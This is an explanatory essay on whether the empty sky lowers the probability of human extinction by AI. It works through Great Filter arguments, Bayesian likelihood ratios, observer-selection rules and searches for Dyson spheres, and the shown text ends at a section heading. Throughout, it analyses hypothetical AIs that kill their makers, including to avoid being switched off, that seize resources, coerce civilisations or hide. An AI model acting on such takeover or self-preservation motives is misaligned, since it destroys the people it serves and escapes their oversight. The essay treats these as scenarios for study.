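# Does an Empty Sky Make Extinction by AI Improbable? Fermi-Paradox and Observer-Selection Arguments

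## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the great number of planets and the absence of any sign of other civilisations. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950, "Where are they?" Our galaxy alone holds something like 100 billion stars, the observable universe holds about as many galaxies, and many of the stars are much older than the Sun. In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) estimated that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, and stopping on the way to build copies of themselves, could reach every planet in the Galaxy within a couple of million years, or within twenty million at a hundredth of light speed. Intelligent life took billions of years to evolve here, so a civilisation with a head start that is slight by comparison could have arrived long ago.

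People often confuse this puzzle with astronomers' failure to find signals or other traces of technology elsewhere in the Galaxy. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) tries to clear up the confusion. The difference matters because we could easily miss a civilisation that broadcasts for two centuries and then dies, but not one that spread through the whole Galaxy a hundred million years ago.

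### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) recast the puzzle as a chain of nine steps: the right star system, self-reproducing molecules such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and an explosion of colonisation that visibly changes most of the universe. Nothing among the billion trillion stars in our past seems to have completed all nine, so at least one step must be very improbable. Hanson called whatever prevents life from completing them the Great Filter. An early filter is one we have already passed, and might be abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter. A late filter is still ahead of us, such as a common tendency of civilisations to destroy themselves.

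Hanson's claim covers only our past light cone, meaning all the places and times from which light could have reached us by now. Similarly, you can hear thunder from lightning that struck ten kilometres away half a minute ago, but not yet from lightning that struck there five seconds ago. If a civilisation began to dismantle stars on the far side of the Galaxy a thousand years ago, that would not contradict the claim, because light from those events could not have reached us yet.

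An easier past implies a harder future because what we see roughly fixes the size of the whole filter. Hanson's illustration has eleven steps, ten behind us and one ahead, with one candidate in a hundred getting through each. That makes one success in 10^22, about the number of stars in the observable universe. If biologists then showed that one in ten gets through each of the ten past steps, the past would account for a factor of only 10^10, and the single step ahead would have to stop all but one civilisation in 10^12. Hanson thought that most of the filter probably lay in the biological steps.

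Bostrom therefore hoped that Mars would turn out to be sterile. If life had begun independently on two planets of one solar system, abiogenesis could hardly be the filter. A fossil trilobite would be worse news than a fossil bacterium, and a fossil vertebrate worse still, because finding more complex life would make more of the past steps unlikely to be the filter.

Bostrom argued that our existence does not show that intelligent life arises easily, because the evidence is subject to an observer selection effect. This is a bias that occurs because observers can only find themselves in conditions that allow observers. Everyone who wonders how often intelligent life arises lives on a planet where it did, whether that happens on a good share of suitable planets or on one in a million billion. Similarly, the fact that none of your ancestors died in childhood does not show that childhood used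 to be safe, since the children who died left no descendants.

A late filter also has to be very thorough. Bostrom thought asteroids would not be enough, because some civilisations would get lucky and go on to colonise the universe. He thought a better candidate was a technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that nearly always ruins it, and his list of possible catastrophes included a superintelligent AI with destructive goals. A civilisation might also survive but never spread, and *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman, 2020) lists technical, economic, political and other obstacles that might keep it at home. These obstacles would have to be just as thorough, since a single exception would leave a visibly settled galaxy.

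### Three conclusions from one silence

AI entered the discussion almost at once, in September 1996, when a correspondent on a mailing list suggested to Hanson that the filter might lie ahead, in ruthless systems that benevolent AIs would have to contain. Hanson (1996) answered in *Re: The Great Filter* that a filter ahead would leave us only one chance in 10^20 of starting a wave of colonisation. People have since used the empty sky to support three conclusions about AI that cannot all be right.

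Some people find the empty sky reassuring. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, an undated forum post, argues that an AI which took the Earth for its own purposes and kept growing would eventually make a star brighten, dim or disappear. If that can happen here, it has probably happened in countless other places, but we see nothing of the kind. The post's author discounts only the scenario in which indifferent machines consume everything. The author still expects some limit to cut growth short, allows that this may be self-annihilation, and thinks the Great Filter is well worth worrying about.

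Others take AI to be the reason for the silence. The radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?* that AI advances much faster than spaceflight, so disaster strikes while a civilisation still lives on one planet, perhaps 100 to 200 years into its technical life. He puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations are broadcasting at one time by multiplying the rate of star formation by several fractions and by L. With optimistic fractions, the result is about 0.01 × L, or one or two civilisations in the Galaxy at any moment, few enough that radio surveys could easily miss them.

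That accounts for the missing broadcasts, but it explains much less about the missing colonies. Garrett's optimistic figures imply one new civilisation every hundred years, or a hundred million over ten billion years at a steady rate. If AI destroyed nearly all of them, nearly all of those AIs must also have failed to spread. Garrett describes wars fought with AI weapons that would destroy both the makers and their machines. But he also describes a superintelligence that kills its makers with a virus once it no longer needs them, and he grants that a machine civilisation would be well suited to space travel. His explanation requires such AIs to remain undetected.

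The remaining conclusion is that civilisations are rare, in which case the silence is not evidence about AI. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that, given how uncertain the early steps are, such as abiogenesis, it is not unlikely that we are alone in the Galaxy, or even in the observable universe. They conclude that the Fermi paradox gives no grounds for pessimism about human survival. An empty sky is also no reason for optimism about AI, since we should have expected one anyway.

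### The argument in numbered premises

Five quantities make it easier to see where these readings part. Let M be the expected number of human-stage civilisations, those at about our present level of technology, in the region we can survey. Let d be the probability that a human-stage civilisation builds a destructive AI, one that kills or permanently displaces it. Let x_AI be the probability that a destructive AI goes on to expand visibly, and let x_S be the same probability for a civilisation that AI did not destroy. Finally, let q be the probability that a human-stage civilisation leads to visible expansion by anyone:

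q = d·x_AI + (1 − d)·x_S

For example, if d is 0.5, x_AI is 0.2 and x_S is 0.4, then q is 0.3. The expected number of visible expansions is M·q.

The reassuring argument then runs as follows.

1. Many human-stage civilisations have arisen in the region we can survey, early enough for us to see what became of them. (M is large.)
2. An AI that destroys its makers often goes on to expand visibly. (x_AI is not small.)
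3. We see no visible expansion.
4. So AI has destroyed few of those civilisations. (d is small.)
5. Our civilisation is typical of those at the human stage.
6. So our own AI will probably not destroy us.

The premises do support a small d. Suppose M is 1,000 and x_AI is 0.5. If d were 0.1, we should expect about fifty expansions by destructive AIs. We see none, so d is probably far smaller. But if d is tiny, nearly all of the thousand civilisations escaped destruction by AI, and none of those expanded visibly either, so x_S can hardly be much more than one in a thousand. We would then have to believe that AIs which kill their makers spread half the time, while civilisations that keep control of their AIs, or never build any, almost never do.

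A reply under the AIpocalypse post makes this objection, asking whether the author really thinks that an AI which destroyed its makers would be more likely to expand than a civilisation that avoided that fate. A later reply gives the argument a weight of zero. The author could say that some other obstacle stops the survivors, but would then have to explain why it doesn't stop the AIs too. If it does stop them, x_AI is small and the silence is no longer evidence against a large d. It is less strained to doubt that M is large, as Sandberg and his co-authors do, whereas Garrett's argument requires x_AI to be close to zero.

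Applying d to us assumes that we are typical, because d describes human-stage civilisations in general. If 30% of patients with some disease die of it, every patient might run a 30% risk. Or 30% might carry a gene that makes the disease fatal, in which case a test could change the forecast for one patient without changing the overall rate. Bostrom thinks that if the filter lies ahead, we have no reason to expect better luck than most species at our stage. That seems right as a starting point, but evidence about how people here actually build AI could move our own chance above or below d. Merely knowing about the filter is poor evidence that we are special if most civilisations at our stage can learn about it too.

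### How evidence changes a probability

Nobody knows M, d or the rest, so the dispute is over how much the silence should change the probabilities we give to their possible values. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence is its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose you think it 50% likely that a neighbour is at home, and that when at home she answers the door four times in five. You knock and nobody comes. The probability that she is at home and doesn't answer is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the probability that she is out and doesn't answer is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The chance that she is at home therefore falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%.

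The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If a dog barks just as often at postmen as at burglars, the ratio is one, and its barking should not change your mind about who is outside. If M is far below one, the ratio for an empty sky is also close to one, because the sky would almost certainly be empty whether AI always destroyed its makers or never did.

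Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, used Bayes' rule to test the claim that finding life elsewhere would be bad news. They defined r as the chance that a suitable planet develops primitive life and s as the chance that such life goes on to produce a civilisation like ours. They then calculated how finding primitive life on another planet would change the expected value of q. When they treated r, s and q as independent and spread each evenly between 0 and 1, the discovery lowered the expected value of q, as Hanson and Bostrom had said. It also did so under a log-uniform prior, a starting probability distribution that gives every order of magnitude equal weight. But when they assumed that r, s and q were all the same unknown number, the discovery raised the expected value of q, because evidence that life develops easily was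 then also evidence that the later steps happen easily.

Verendel and Häggström reasonably thought this last assumption a bit too extreme. Still, it shows that "easier past, harder future" follows only with something like the assumption that the difficulty of the early steps is a poor predictor of the difficulty of the later ones.

### Two rules for reasoning from our own existence

Like Bostrom, Verendel and Häggström left the fact that we evolved out of their data. They added that whether to leave it out is unsettled and seems to depend on a choice between two rules, which a coin toss can illustrate. Someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. You are one of the people created, and you don't know the result.

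The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that a possible world gains probability in proportion to how many observers in our situation it contains. Suppose a fair coin toss creates 10 people on heads and 1,000 on tails, and you are one of the people created. Tails would produce a hundred times as many people in your position, so under SIA its probability is 1000/1010, or about 99%.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from the actual observers in a chosen reference class, the set of observers you count yourself among. There would be people to draw from whichever way the coin fell, so finding that you exist leaves the probability of tails at 50%.

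Suppose that the people occupy numbered rooms, filled in order from number 1, and you find that you are in room 7. A random person had one chance in ten of getting that room if the coin fell heads, and one in a thousand if it fell tails. Under SSA you should now be about 99% sure of heads. Under SIA the new evidence exactly cancels the earlier lean towards tails, and you are back at 50%. If we apply the same reasoning to civilisations, a follower of SIA starts with a strong lean towards a large M that a follower of SSA does not share, so they can disagree about what an empty sky shows.

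## Would an AI that destroyed its makers be visible from Earth?

Most catastrophes that could end a civilisation would leave nothing for a distant astronomer to see. If an engineered plague killed everybody on a planet a thousand light years away, its sun would look the same. A destructive AI could be different, because it might outlive its victims and keep building. Hanson therefore remarked that an unfriendly super-AI "should be visible". If he is right, x_AI is large, as the reassuring argument requires.

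Katja Grace, who writes about the future of AI, argued in a 2010 blog post, *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*, that an AI that killed its makers and then spread would not count as part of the Great Filter, which has to prevent expansion. A superintelligent AI would presumably be better at settling the stars than people are. Evidence for a late filter is therefore not evidence for that kind of disaster. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI), argued that AI can't be the main thing that stops civilisations like ours, because we see no such AI and none has wiped us out.

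If AIs that destroy their makers usually expand, they don't explain the empty sky. But this doesn't show that AI is unlikely to kill us, since the sky would be just as empty if nobody else had ever reached our stage.

### Could it spread?

The physical case for expansion relies on self-replicating probes like those in Bostrom's estimate, because whoever launches them has to build only the first few. If each probe built two copies of itself, after 37 rounds of doubling there would be more probes than stars in the Galaxy. Travel would take up most of the time. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) notes that Michael Hart reached a figure similar to Bostrom's in 1975, between 650,000 and two million years at a tenth of the speed of light.

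The energy cost looks modest as well. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is

½mv² = ½ × 10 kg × (3 × 10^6 m/s)² = 4.5 × 10^13 joules,

or 12.5 gigawatt-hours. About that much sunlight falls in nine hours on a square kilometre of space at the Earth's distance from the Sun. The figure leaves out losses in the engine and the cost of stopping at the other end. But a thousand times as much energy would still be less than a thousandth of the electricity the world generates in a year. Ivliev counts roughly 10,000 target systems within 100 light years, so one launch a year for 10,000 years would supply a probe for each.

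Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg (2013) went much further in *Eternity in Six Hours*, a study of travel between galaxies. They imagined a civilisation that dismantles Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next, so the work speeds up, and they estimated it would take about thirty years. The swarm could then launch probes towards every galaxy within reach, using roughly the energy the Sun gives off in six hours. That is more than humanity would use in ten billion years at the present rate, but it is little for a civilisation that has already built the swarm. They also concluded that civilisations in millions of other galaxies could have reached us by now with similar methods, which makes the region we can survey much larger than the Milky Way.

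Replication is the shakiest part of this scenario. Nobody has built a machine that can turn raw rock into a copy of itself, and Ivliev notes that no existing system can even repair itself off the Earth without supplies from home. He guesses that an AI-run industry able to do so is 50 to 200 years away, but admits that the estimate is rough. Still, an AI that had outlived its makers could spend a million years on the problem and have time to cross the Galaxy.

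### Would it have any reason to?

The usual argument about an AI's motives comes from Bostrom, and *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023) applies it to the Fermi paradox. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will still share many intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. For example, more energy and matter would help an AI that proves theorems to run more computers, and an AI that guards a building to build better defences. We can therefore expect many AIs to seek resources even if we don't know their final goals.

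Bailey uses these theses to argue that AI is a good candidate for the Great Filter. But they also create a problem for that idea, because an AI that gathers resources without limit ought to have altered its surroundings by now. Bailey suggests that the first such AI might be moving through space and killing any biological rivals that reveal themselves. One AI could do this across a whole galaxy, so the explanation doesn't require each civilisation to be destroyed by its own AI. However, it assumes that the AI has spread across the Galaxy and left nearly all of its stars alone, which is unlikely for an AI with the intermediate goals Bailey lists.

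The convergence thesis shows that more resources would help with most goals, but an AI would expand into space to get them only if it judged the gain worth the effort and the wait. At a hundredth of the speed of light, a probe needs more than four centuries to reach the nearest star. An AI whose goal concerned only the next ten years would gain nothing by sending one. A destructive AI could therefore have reasons to stay at home, though it is harder to explain why nearly all such AIs would.

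### How many exceptions can an empty sky allow?

Suppose that AI has destroyed 900 civilisations in the region we can survey, and that each AI independently had the same chance, x_AI, of expanding visibly. The probability that none did is (1 − x_AI)^900. If x_AI is one in a hundred, this probability is about one in 8,500. For an even chance of an empty sky, x_AI must be about one in 1,300. If AI destroyed nearly all of the hundred million civilisations that Garrett's figures imply, an even chance requires an x_AI of about one in 140 million.

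Different obstacles may stop different AIs, so no single explanation has to cover them all. Suppose one destructive AI in ten avoids destroying itself, one in ten of those has any use for distant resources, and one in ten of those would expand in a way we could see. Then x_AI is one in a thousand, and the chance that none of the 900 has visibly expanded is about 40%. Several moderate explanations can therefore combine to make the absence of visible expansion plausible, but they still fall far short of what Garrett's numbers require.

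Some obstacles would also stop every AI, whatever it wanted. If physics made travel between the stars impossible, for example, no AI could spread beyond its own star system. Motives are a less dependable explanation for an empty sky, because AIs built on separate planets for separate purposes may well pursue different goals.

### AIs that never leave home

The forum post *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* argues that either the arrival of superhuman AI destroys both the makers and the AI, or humanity is the first species in the Galaxy to get this far. The post favours the second explanation, but the first is not hard to imagine. An AI might release a lethal virus while power stations and chip factories still needed human workers, and then stop working when the spare parts ran out. Or several AIs might fight a war that destroyed them and everything around them.

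For this to explain the silence, nearly every destructive AI has to be capable enough to kill a civilisation but not capable enough to survive its collapse. A war would also have to destroy every probe that had already left. Some AIs are probably like this, perhaps including most of the early and clumsy ones. But even if 99% of them were, nine of the 900 would be left.

Garrett's argument relies on AI advancing faster than spaceflight. This is a good reason to expect people to be confined to one planet when disaster strikes, but a much weaker reason to expect their AI to stay there, since slow progress in spaceflight would only delay an AI that survived. Garrett also thinks that the first light electronic probes, possibly carrying AI, might set off for the nearest star before the end of this century. That is within the 100 to 200 years he allows a technical civilisation, a range that overlaps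 with Ivliev's 50 to 200 years for self-extending industry in space. On these figures, a civilisation would collapse at about the time its machines became able to leave, whereas Garrett's argument requires the collapse to come first almost everywhere and to destroy the machines as well.

Machines might also stop without any catastrophe. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, argues that prosperous species stop having enough children to replace themselves. If world fertility settled at 1.35 births per woman, his model projects that fewer than 10,000 people would remain soon after the year 3000. Machines would do more of the work as the population shrank, but he expects them to remain tools and to stop operating once nobody was left to use them.

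Dougan argues that machines will not become conscious because, if they did, we would see them colonising the universe. He infers this from the silence, so he can't also use it as independent support for his explanation of the silence. Machines also don't seem to need consciousness to spread. Bacteria spread without, as far as anyone knows, being aware of it, and a probe that mines asteroids and copies itself might do the same.

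The demography is doubtful as well. Dougan writes that world fertility has fallen by 15% a year since 2016, which would have cut it by about two-thirds by 2023, yet he also describes a recent fall from 2.5 to 2.2. The decline would also have to wipe out nearly every species that reached our stage, even those in which some groups kept having large families, and none of them could leave behind a self-maintaining machine during the centuries this took. Strictly speaking, AI doesn't destroy anyone in this story, so it gives a reason why x_S might be small but little information about x_AI.

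### AIs that could leave but don't

The astrophysicists Mario Livio and Martin Rees suggested in 2024 that AI might not be subject to the laws of evolution and so might have no drive to expand. Natural selection favoured organisms that spread into new territory, but a designed AI need not have inherited that tendency. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* objects that an AI aggressive enough to kill its creators would probably have at least some interest in expanding.

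The objection is good but not conclusive. An AI might kill its makers for a local reason, such as to prevent them from switching it off, and might then have everything it needed. In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2024) points to another possible reason for restraint, that each addition of material wealth may bring less benefit than the last. But even an AI that could gain the energy of a billion stars would have reason to expand to the last one if it valued that star more than the resources needed to send a probe there.

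The astrophysicist Sergey Popov (2026) expects civilisations to hand more and more of their large decisions to AI as they become too complex for anyone else to manage. He thinks that rational AI would then see no point in spreading across the Galaxy if the motives for doing so were prestige and romance. Ivliev accepts this about prestige but replies that what is rational depends on one's goals, and that survival alone is reason enough to keep a backup somewhere else. He puts the condition as

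pV > c.

Here p is the probability, per billion years, of a local catastrophe that would end a civilisation without backups, V is the value the civilisation places on its own survival, and c is the energy the backups would need. If p is one in a thousand and a civilisation values its survival as highly as its whole energy budget, it should be willing to use up to a thousandth of its energy on backups. Ivliev thinks backups would need far less than that, and points out that only some civilisations need to satisfy the condition, because one old civilisation could seed a large region within a few million years.

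The inequality leaves out a risk that could matter a great deal to an AI. A copy four light years away can't get an answer from home in less than eight years, and over thousands of years it might develop other goals and become a rival. An AI that had turned on its own makers might take that risk seriously. Ivliev expects careful AIs to limit and audit their probes for this sort of reason, but the audits would be subject to the same delay. This risk seems a better reason for an AI to stay at home than a lack of romance, although it wouldn't apply to an AI that could reliably copy its goals. Popov's argument also concerns AIs that advise or govern a living civilisation, so it bears more on x_S than on what an AI would do after killing everyone.

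An AI might also hide. *The Dark Planet: Why the Fermi Paradox Survives Critique*, another forum post, argues that a superintelligence might expect older and stronger powers to destroy anyone who revealed a location, and so make camouflage its first priority. It adds that an AI that thinks millions of times faster than we do might find the physical universe intolerably slow and turn inward instead. Ivliev replies to this second point that an AI could spend nearly all its resources on computation at home and still send out a few backups. A young AI might also be unable to hide. Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen for about two billion years, so older powers with good telescopes would have known about the planet long before anyone here could build a radio. If the AI had no evidence that such powers existed, it would be giving up a great deal to avoid a threat it had only guessed at.

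A 2026 forum post, *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, proposes that AI keeps civilisations small by force. Large-scale industry in space needs enormous amounts of computation, and anyone with that much computation has strong economic reasons to build human-level or better AI first. The post argues that people are unlikely to limit their own expansion for long, so something must be stopping civilisations like ours from spreading, most likely a powerful AI. The AI could kill its makers, persuade them or coerce them. The post considers coercion the most probable, because killing would explain the silence only if the AI also limited its own expansion, and persuasion would have to work on everyone permanently. Under the definition used here, an AI that took permanent control would be destructive even if nobody died.

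A commenter on the post replies that we don't see any large AI civilisations either, so whether AIs dominate their makers is a separate matter. The post's defence is that a dominant AI can enforce one consistent set of preferences, whereas a free civilisation contains many parties, any of whom might decide to leave. Central control does make a single civilisation less likely to launch probes. If a hundred independent groups each had a 5% chance of launching them, the chance that none would is about 0.6%, whereas a single ruler with the same 5% chance would stay at home 95% of the time. The defence is much weaker across many civilisations, because the chance that 900 independent rulers would all stay at home is about 10^-20, even if each had a 95% chance of doing so. The post assumes that AIs built on different planets would come to regard open-ended growth as dangerous or immoral, but it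 gives little reason why they should.

It also treats humanity being first as an unlikely possibility that needs special support, whereas Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found that we could well be alone.

### Expansion that nobody would notice

Ivliev thinks an advanced civilisation would spread quietly, unlike the visible expansion discussed so far. Its small probes would hibernate for long periods, use little power, communicate rarely and leave planets with life alone. If each successful probe built only two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion within a few million years, and none would need to dim a star.

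If destructive AIs spread like this, x_AI could be close to zero even though nearly all of them expanded. But Ivliev's reasons for quietness better fit civilisations that want to preserve knowledge and life and avoid interfering with other biospheres. An AI that killed its makers because it had a use for their planet would be unlikely to leave every other planet untouched. Some destructive AIs might keep quiet for other reasons, such as caution, but each of them and every descendant of its probes would have to stay quiet for millions of years. Ivliev himself doesn't think that quiet probes are all around us. He considers it simpler to suppose that no old civilisation with this kind of industry arose close enough to reach us.

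Settlement could also be patchy. ESA's *Investigating Fermi paradox* (2025) describes simulations in which, under certain assumptions, a galaxy reaches a steady state of populated clusters separated by empty regions. We might live in one of the empty regions, which could explain why nobody has come here, but we could still look from a distance for large engineering works in the populated clusters.

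### What have astronomers looked for?

Energy use on a very large scale is hard to hide. A civilisation that surrounded its star with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would eventually have to release the captured energy as heat, so the star would look fainter in visible light and brighter in the infrared. If a civilisation did this to most of the stars in a galaxy, the whole galaxy would show the same change.

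The G-HAT survey looked for such galaxies in data from NASA's infrared satellite WISE. Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues (2015) examined about 100,000 galaxies and found none that turned more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared heat. About fifty were bright enough in the infrared to be compatible with a figure above 50%, but dust warmed by young stars glows in the same way, so their brightness is only weak evidence of a civilisation. The survey could have missed a civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's light.

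The strength of this evidence about destructive AI depends on how many civilisations those galaxies have produced. The survey covered about one in a million of the galaxies in the observable universe. If each had produced a hundred million human-stage civilisations, M for this survey alone would be 10^13, and finding no converted galaxies would be very hard to reconcile with AIs that expand. If only one galaxy in a million ever produces a civilisation, M would be 0.1, and the survey would probably have found no converted galaxies even if such AIs do expand.

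Other searches have looked at individual stars. In Project Hephaistos, Matías Suazo and colleagues (2024) combined measurements of about five million stars in our Galaxy and found seven dim red ones with more infrared light than the team could readily explain. Later that year, Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion reported radio sources close to three of the seven and suggested that distant dusty galaxies were producing the extra infrared.

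The five million stars searched are about one in 20,000 of those in the Galaxy. If an AI had spread throughout the Galaxy and enclosed even a thousandth of its stars, the sample would contain thousands of Dyson spheres. But the sample would almost certainly not include an AI that had killed its makers, enclosed its own sun and gone no further. The search is therefore much stronger evidence against wide expansion in our Galaxy than against destructive AI that stays in one system.

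Searches for small objects have hardly begun. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* (2026) points out that much of the Solar System remains unsearched for them, and suggests that AI models might look for artefacts in the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter's detailed images of the Moon. A dormant 10-kilogram probe on an asteroid could go undetected for a very long time.

The Solar System may be the most sensitive detector of large-scale expansion. Mercury is intact and the Sun's light still escapes into space uncollected, so no AI that takes every star it can reach has reached the Sun. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right about travel between galaxies, this observation would be evidence about millions of galaxies, including many that no infrared survey has examined closely. It is also the observation most exposed to a selection effect, because nobody would be here to make it if an AI had dismantled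 the planets a billion years ago.

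## How far does an empty sky lower the probability of extinction by AI?

The answer depends on how likely an empty sky is for given values of M, d, x_AI and x_S. Suppose that each of N planets independently has the same small chance p of producing a visible expansion. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N. When N is large and p is small, this is very close to exp(−N·p), where exp(−n) means 1/e^n and e is about 2.718. N·p is the expected number of visible expansions, which is the same thing as M·q. So the probability of seeing no expansion is

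exp(−M·q), with q = d·x_AI + (1 − d)·x_S.

If we expect to see one expansion, there is still a 37% chance of seeing none. If we expect to see ten, that chance is about one in 22,000.

Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, derive the same formula for civilisations that send signals. They show that the formula holds even if the planets differ, because only the total expected number matters. We can therefore treat q as an average over civilisations with very different prospects.

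Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, apply the formula to civilisations that spread between galaxies. They multiply the expected number by the share of expansions that a survey would detect, and by 1 − v³, where v is the speed of expansion as a fraction of the speed of light. The second factor excludes expansions that would already have reached us, which at 90% of light speed are about 73% of those in our past light cone. Whether the absence of such expansions is also evidence depends on how we treat observer selection effects.

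### When is the silence evidence about d?

We can rewrite q as x_S + d·(x_AI − x_S). The x_S at the front is the same for every value of d, so it cancels when we compare two of them. If d_low and d_high are two possible values of d, the silence favours d_low by a factor of

exp(M·(x_AI − x_S)·(d_high − d_low)).

If destructive AIs expand exactly as often as other civilisations, the exponent is zero and the factor is one. The silence is then no evidence about d, however large M is. This would be true if travel between the stars were impossible, since x_AI and x_S would both be zero. It would also be true if every civilisation eventually built an AI that expanded, whether or not its makers survived.

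If destructive AIs expand more often than other civilisations, the silence lowers the probability of a large d, as the reassuring argument requires. If they expand less often, the silence raises it, which is how Garrett's explanation works. But d must then be extremely high to explain the silence. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* notes that even if 99% of civilisations annihilated themselves, this would do little to resolve the paradox. If M is 1,000, survivors always expand and destructive AIs never do, we should still expect ten expansions when d is 0.99. For an even chance of an empty sky, d would have to be about 0.9993.

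Ivliev accepts that AI may destroy some civilisations before they leave their planet, but finds it hard to explain why one that survived this danger wouldn't send out probes. If the probes were visible, x_S would be larger than x_AI, and the silence would raise our estimate of d. But he expects the probes to be quiet, so x_S could be close to zero as well.

Whichever of x_AI and x_S is larger, the factor is close to one if M is far below one.

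### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any published estimate. Let x_AI be 0.5 and x_S be 0.1, and suppose that you give even odds to d = 0.1 and d = 0.9. Then q is 0.14 if d is 0.1, and 0.46 if d is 0.9. With M = 10, the probabilities of an empty sky are

exp(−1.4) ≈ 0.247 and exp(−4.6) ≈ 0.010.

The likelihood ratio is about 24.5, so the probability that d is 0.9 falls from 50% to 1/(1 + 24.5), or about 4%.

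The overall risk that AI destroys a typical civilisation is 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.1, or about 13%. This is more than 4% because, even if d is 0.1, a civilisation has one chance in ten of being destroyed. The fall from 50% would still be large.

Suppose you don't know M either, and give even odds to M = 10 and M = one in a million. If M is one in a million, the sky is almost certain to be empty whatever d is. The probability of an empty sky is therefore about 0.5 × 0.247 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.623 if d is 0.1, and 0.5 × 0.010 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.505 if d is 0.9. The probability that d is 0.9 falls only to 0.505/(0.623 + 0.505), or about 45%, and the risk to a typical civilisation falls from 50% to 46%. The empty sky has a larger effect on your estimate of M, lowering the probability that M is 10 from 50% to about 11%.

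A larger M does not restore the strength of the argument. If M is either 1,000 or one in a million, an empty sky all but rules out 1,000, because we should have seen more than a hundred expansions even if d were 0.1. That leaves one in a million, and with M that small the silence is no evidence about d, so the probability that d is 0.9 goes back to 50%. With the other numbers unchanged, no choice of the larger M brings that probability below 42%.

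A more general limit comes from the probability, w, that there is practically nobody else to see. The sky is empty with probability at least w, however large d is, and with probability at most one if d is small. An empty sky therefore can't favour a small d over a large one by a factor of more than 1/w. If you think there is a one in three chance that we are alone, the factor is at most three, and an empty sky can't lower a 50% probability of a large d below 25%. This holds for any values of x_AI and x_S, provided that your estimate of w doesn't depend on d.

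If you are instead sure that M is 1,000, the silence favours d = 0.1 by an enormous factor, but an empty sky would be almost impossible under either value of d. As before, it makes more sense to doubt M or x_S.

### Which of the unknowns should we revise?

We could also revise x_AI. If we keep M at 10 and x_S at 0.1 but are unsure whether destructive AIs expand, we might give even odds to x_AI = 0.5 and x_AI = 0. The silence then raises the probability that d is 0.9 from 50% to about 58%, even though the average x_AI of 0.25 is well above x_S, which would suggest that silence should lower d.

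This happens because the sky is most likely to be empty if AI destroys nearly everyone and then doesn't expand. With d at 0.9 and x_AI at zero, the chance of an empty sky is 90%. The silence is therefore strong evidence against AIs that both destroy their makers and expand, but it is compatible with AIs that destroy their makers and don't expand. Someone unsure about x_AI could reasonably find the empty sky slightly worrying.

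*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) shows a similar spread of explanations in a computer experiment that models signals rather than expansion. Spahn and Teufl drew 100,000 random sets of values for factors such as how long life takes to arise, how long civilisations keep signalling and how often life dies out. They kept the sets that gave us at most a 5% chance of having received a signal from within 500 light years during the last 65 years.

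In the sets that Spahn and Teufl kept, life tended to arise and advance slowly, and signalling civilisations tended to be short-lived. When life arose quickly, intelligence usually took a long time to follow, and vice versa. They found a continuum of solutions rather than separate clusters. The closest thing to d in their model is the probability that when a civilisation stops signalling, intelligent life on its planet also ends. Its distribution in these sets was only very slightly skewed.

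The 5% cut-off is stricter than Bayes' rule would be. A set of values that gives a 40% chance of contact gives a 60% chance of silence, so silence is hardly a reason to reject it. A less strict test would leave an even wider range of explanations.

### A late filter leaves little room for expanding AI

The 2012 post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* points out a trade-off. The more of the filter you place ahead of us, the less of it can consist of AIs that expand. This follows from the formula because q can't be smaller than d·x_AI, the probability that a civilisation is destroyed by an AI that then expands visibly. If we want an empty sky to have at least a 5% chance, M·q can be at most about 3, so

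d·x_AI ≤ 3/M.

If M is 100, at most 3% of human-stage civilisations can be destroyed by an AI that goes on to fill its galaxy. If M is a million, the limit is three in a million. If M is one, there is no limit, because we would still have a 37% chance of seeing nothing even if every civilisation were destroyed this way.

Evidence that the early steps are easy, such as fossils on Mars, therefore increases M, which strengthens the case for some late filter, but it also makes expanding AI a worse candidate for that filter. The inequality does not limit the probability of AIs that kill their makers but do not expand, or of other disasters.

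The trade-off is also little comfort to anyone who hopes that our descendants will settle the Galaxy, because the same limit applies to (1 − d)·x_S, the probability that a civilisation avoids destruction by AI and expands visibly. If M is a million, that probability is at most about three in a million.

### How much depends on the prior?

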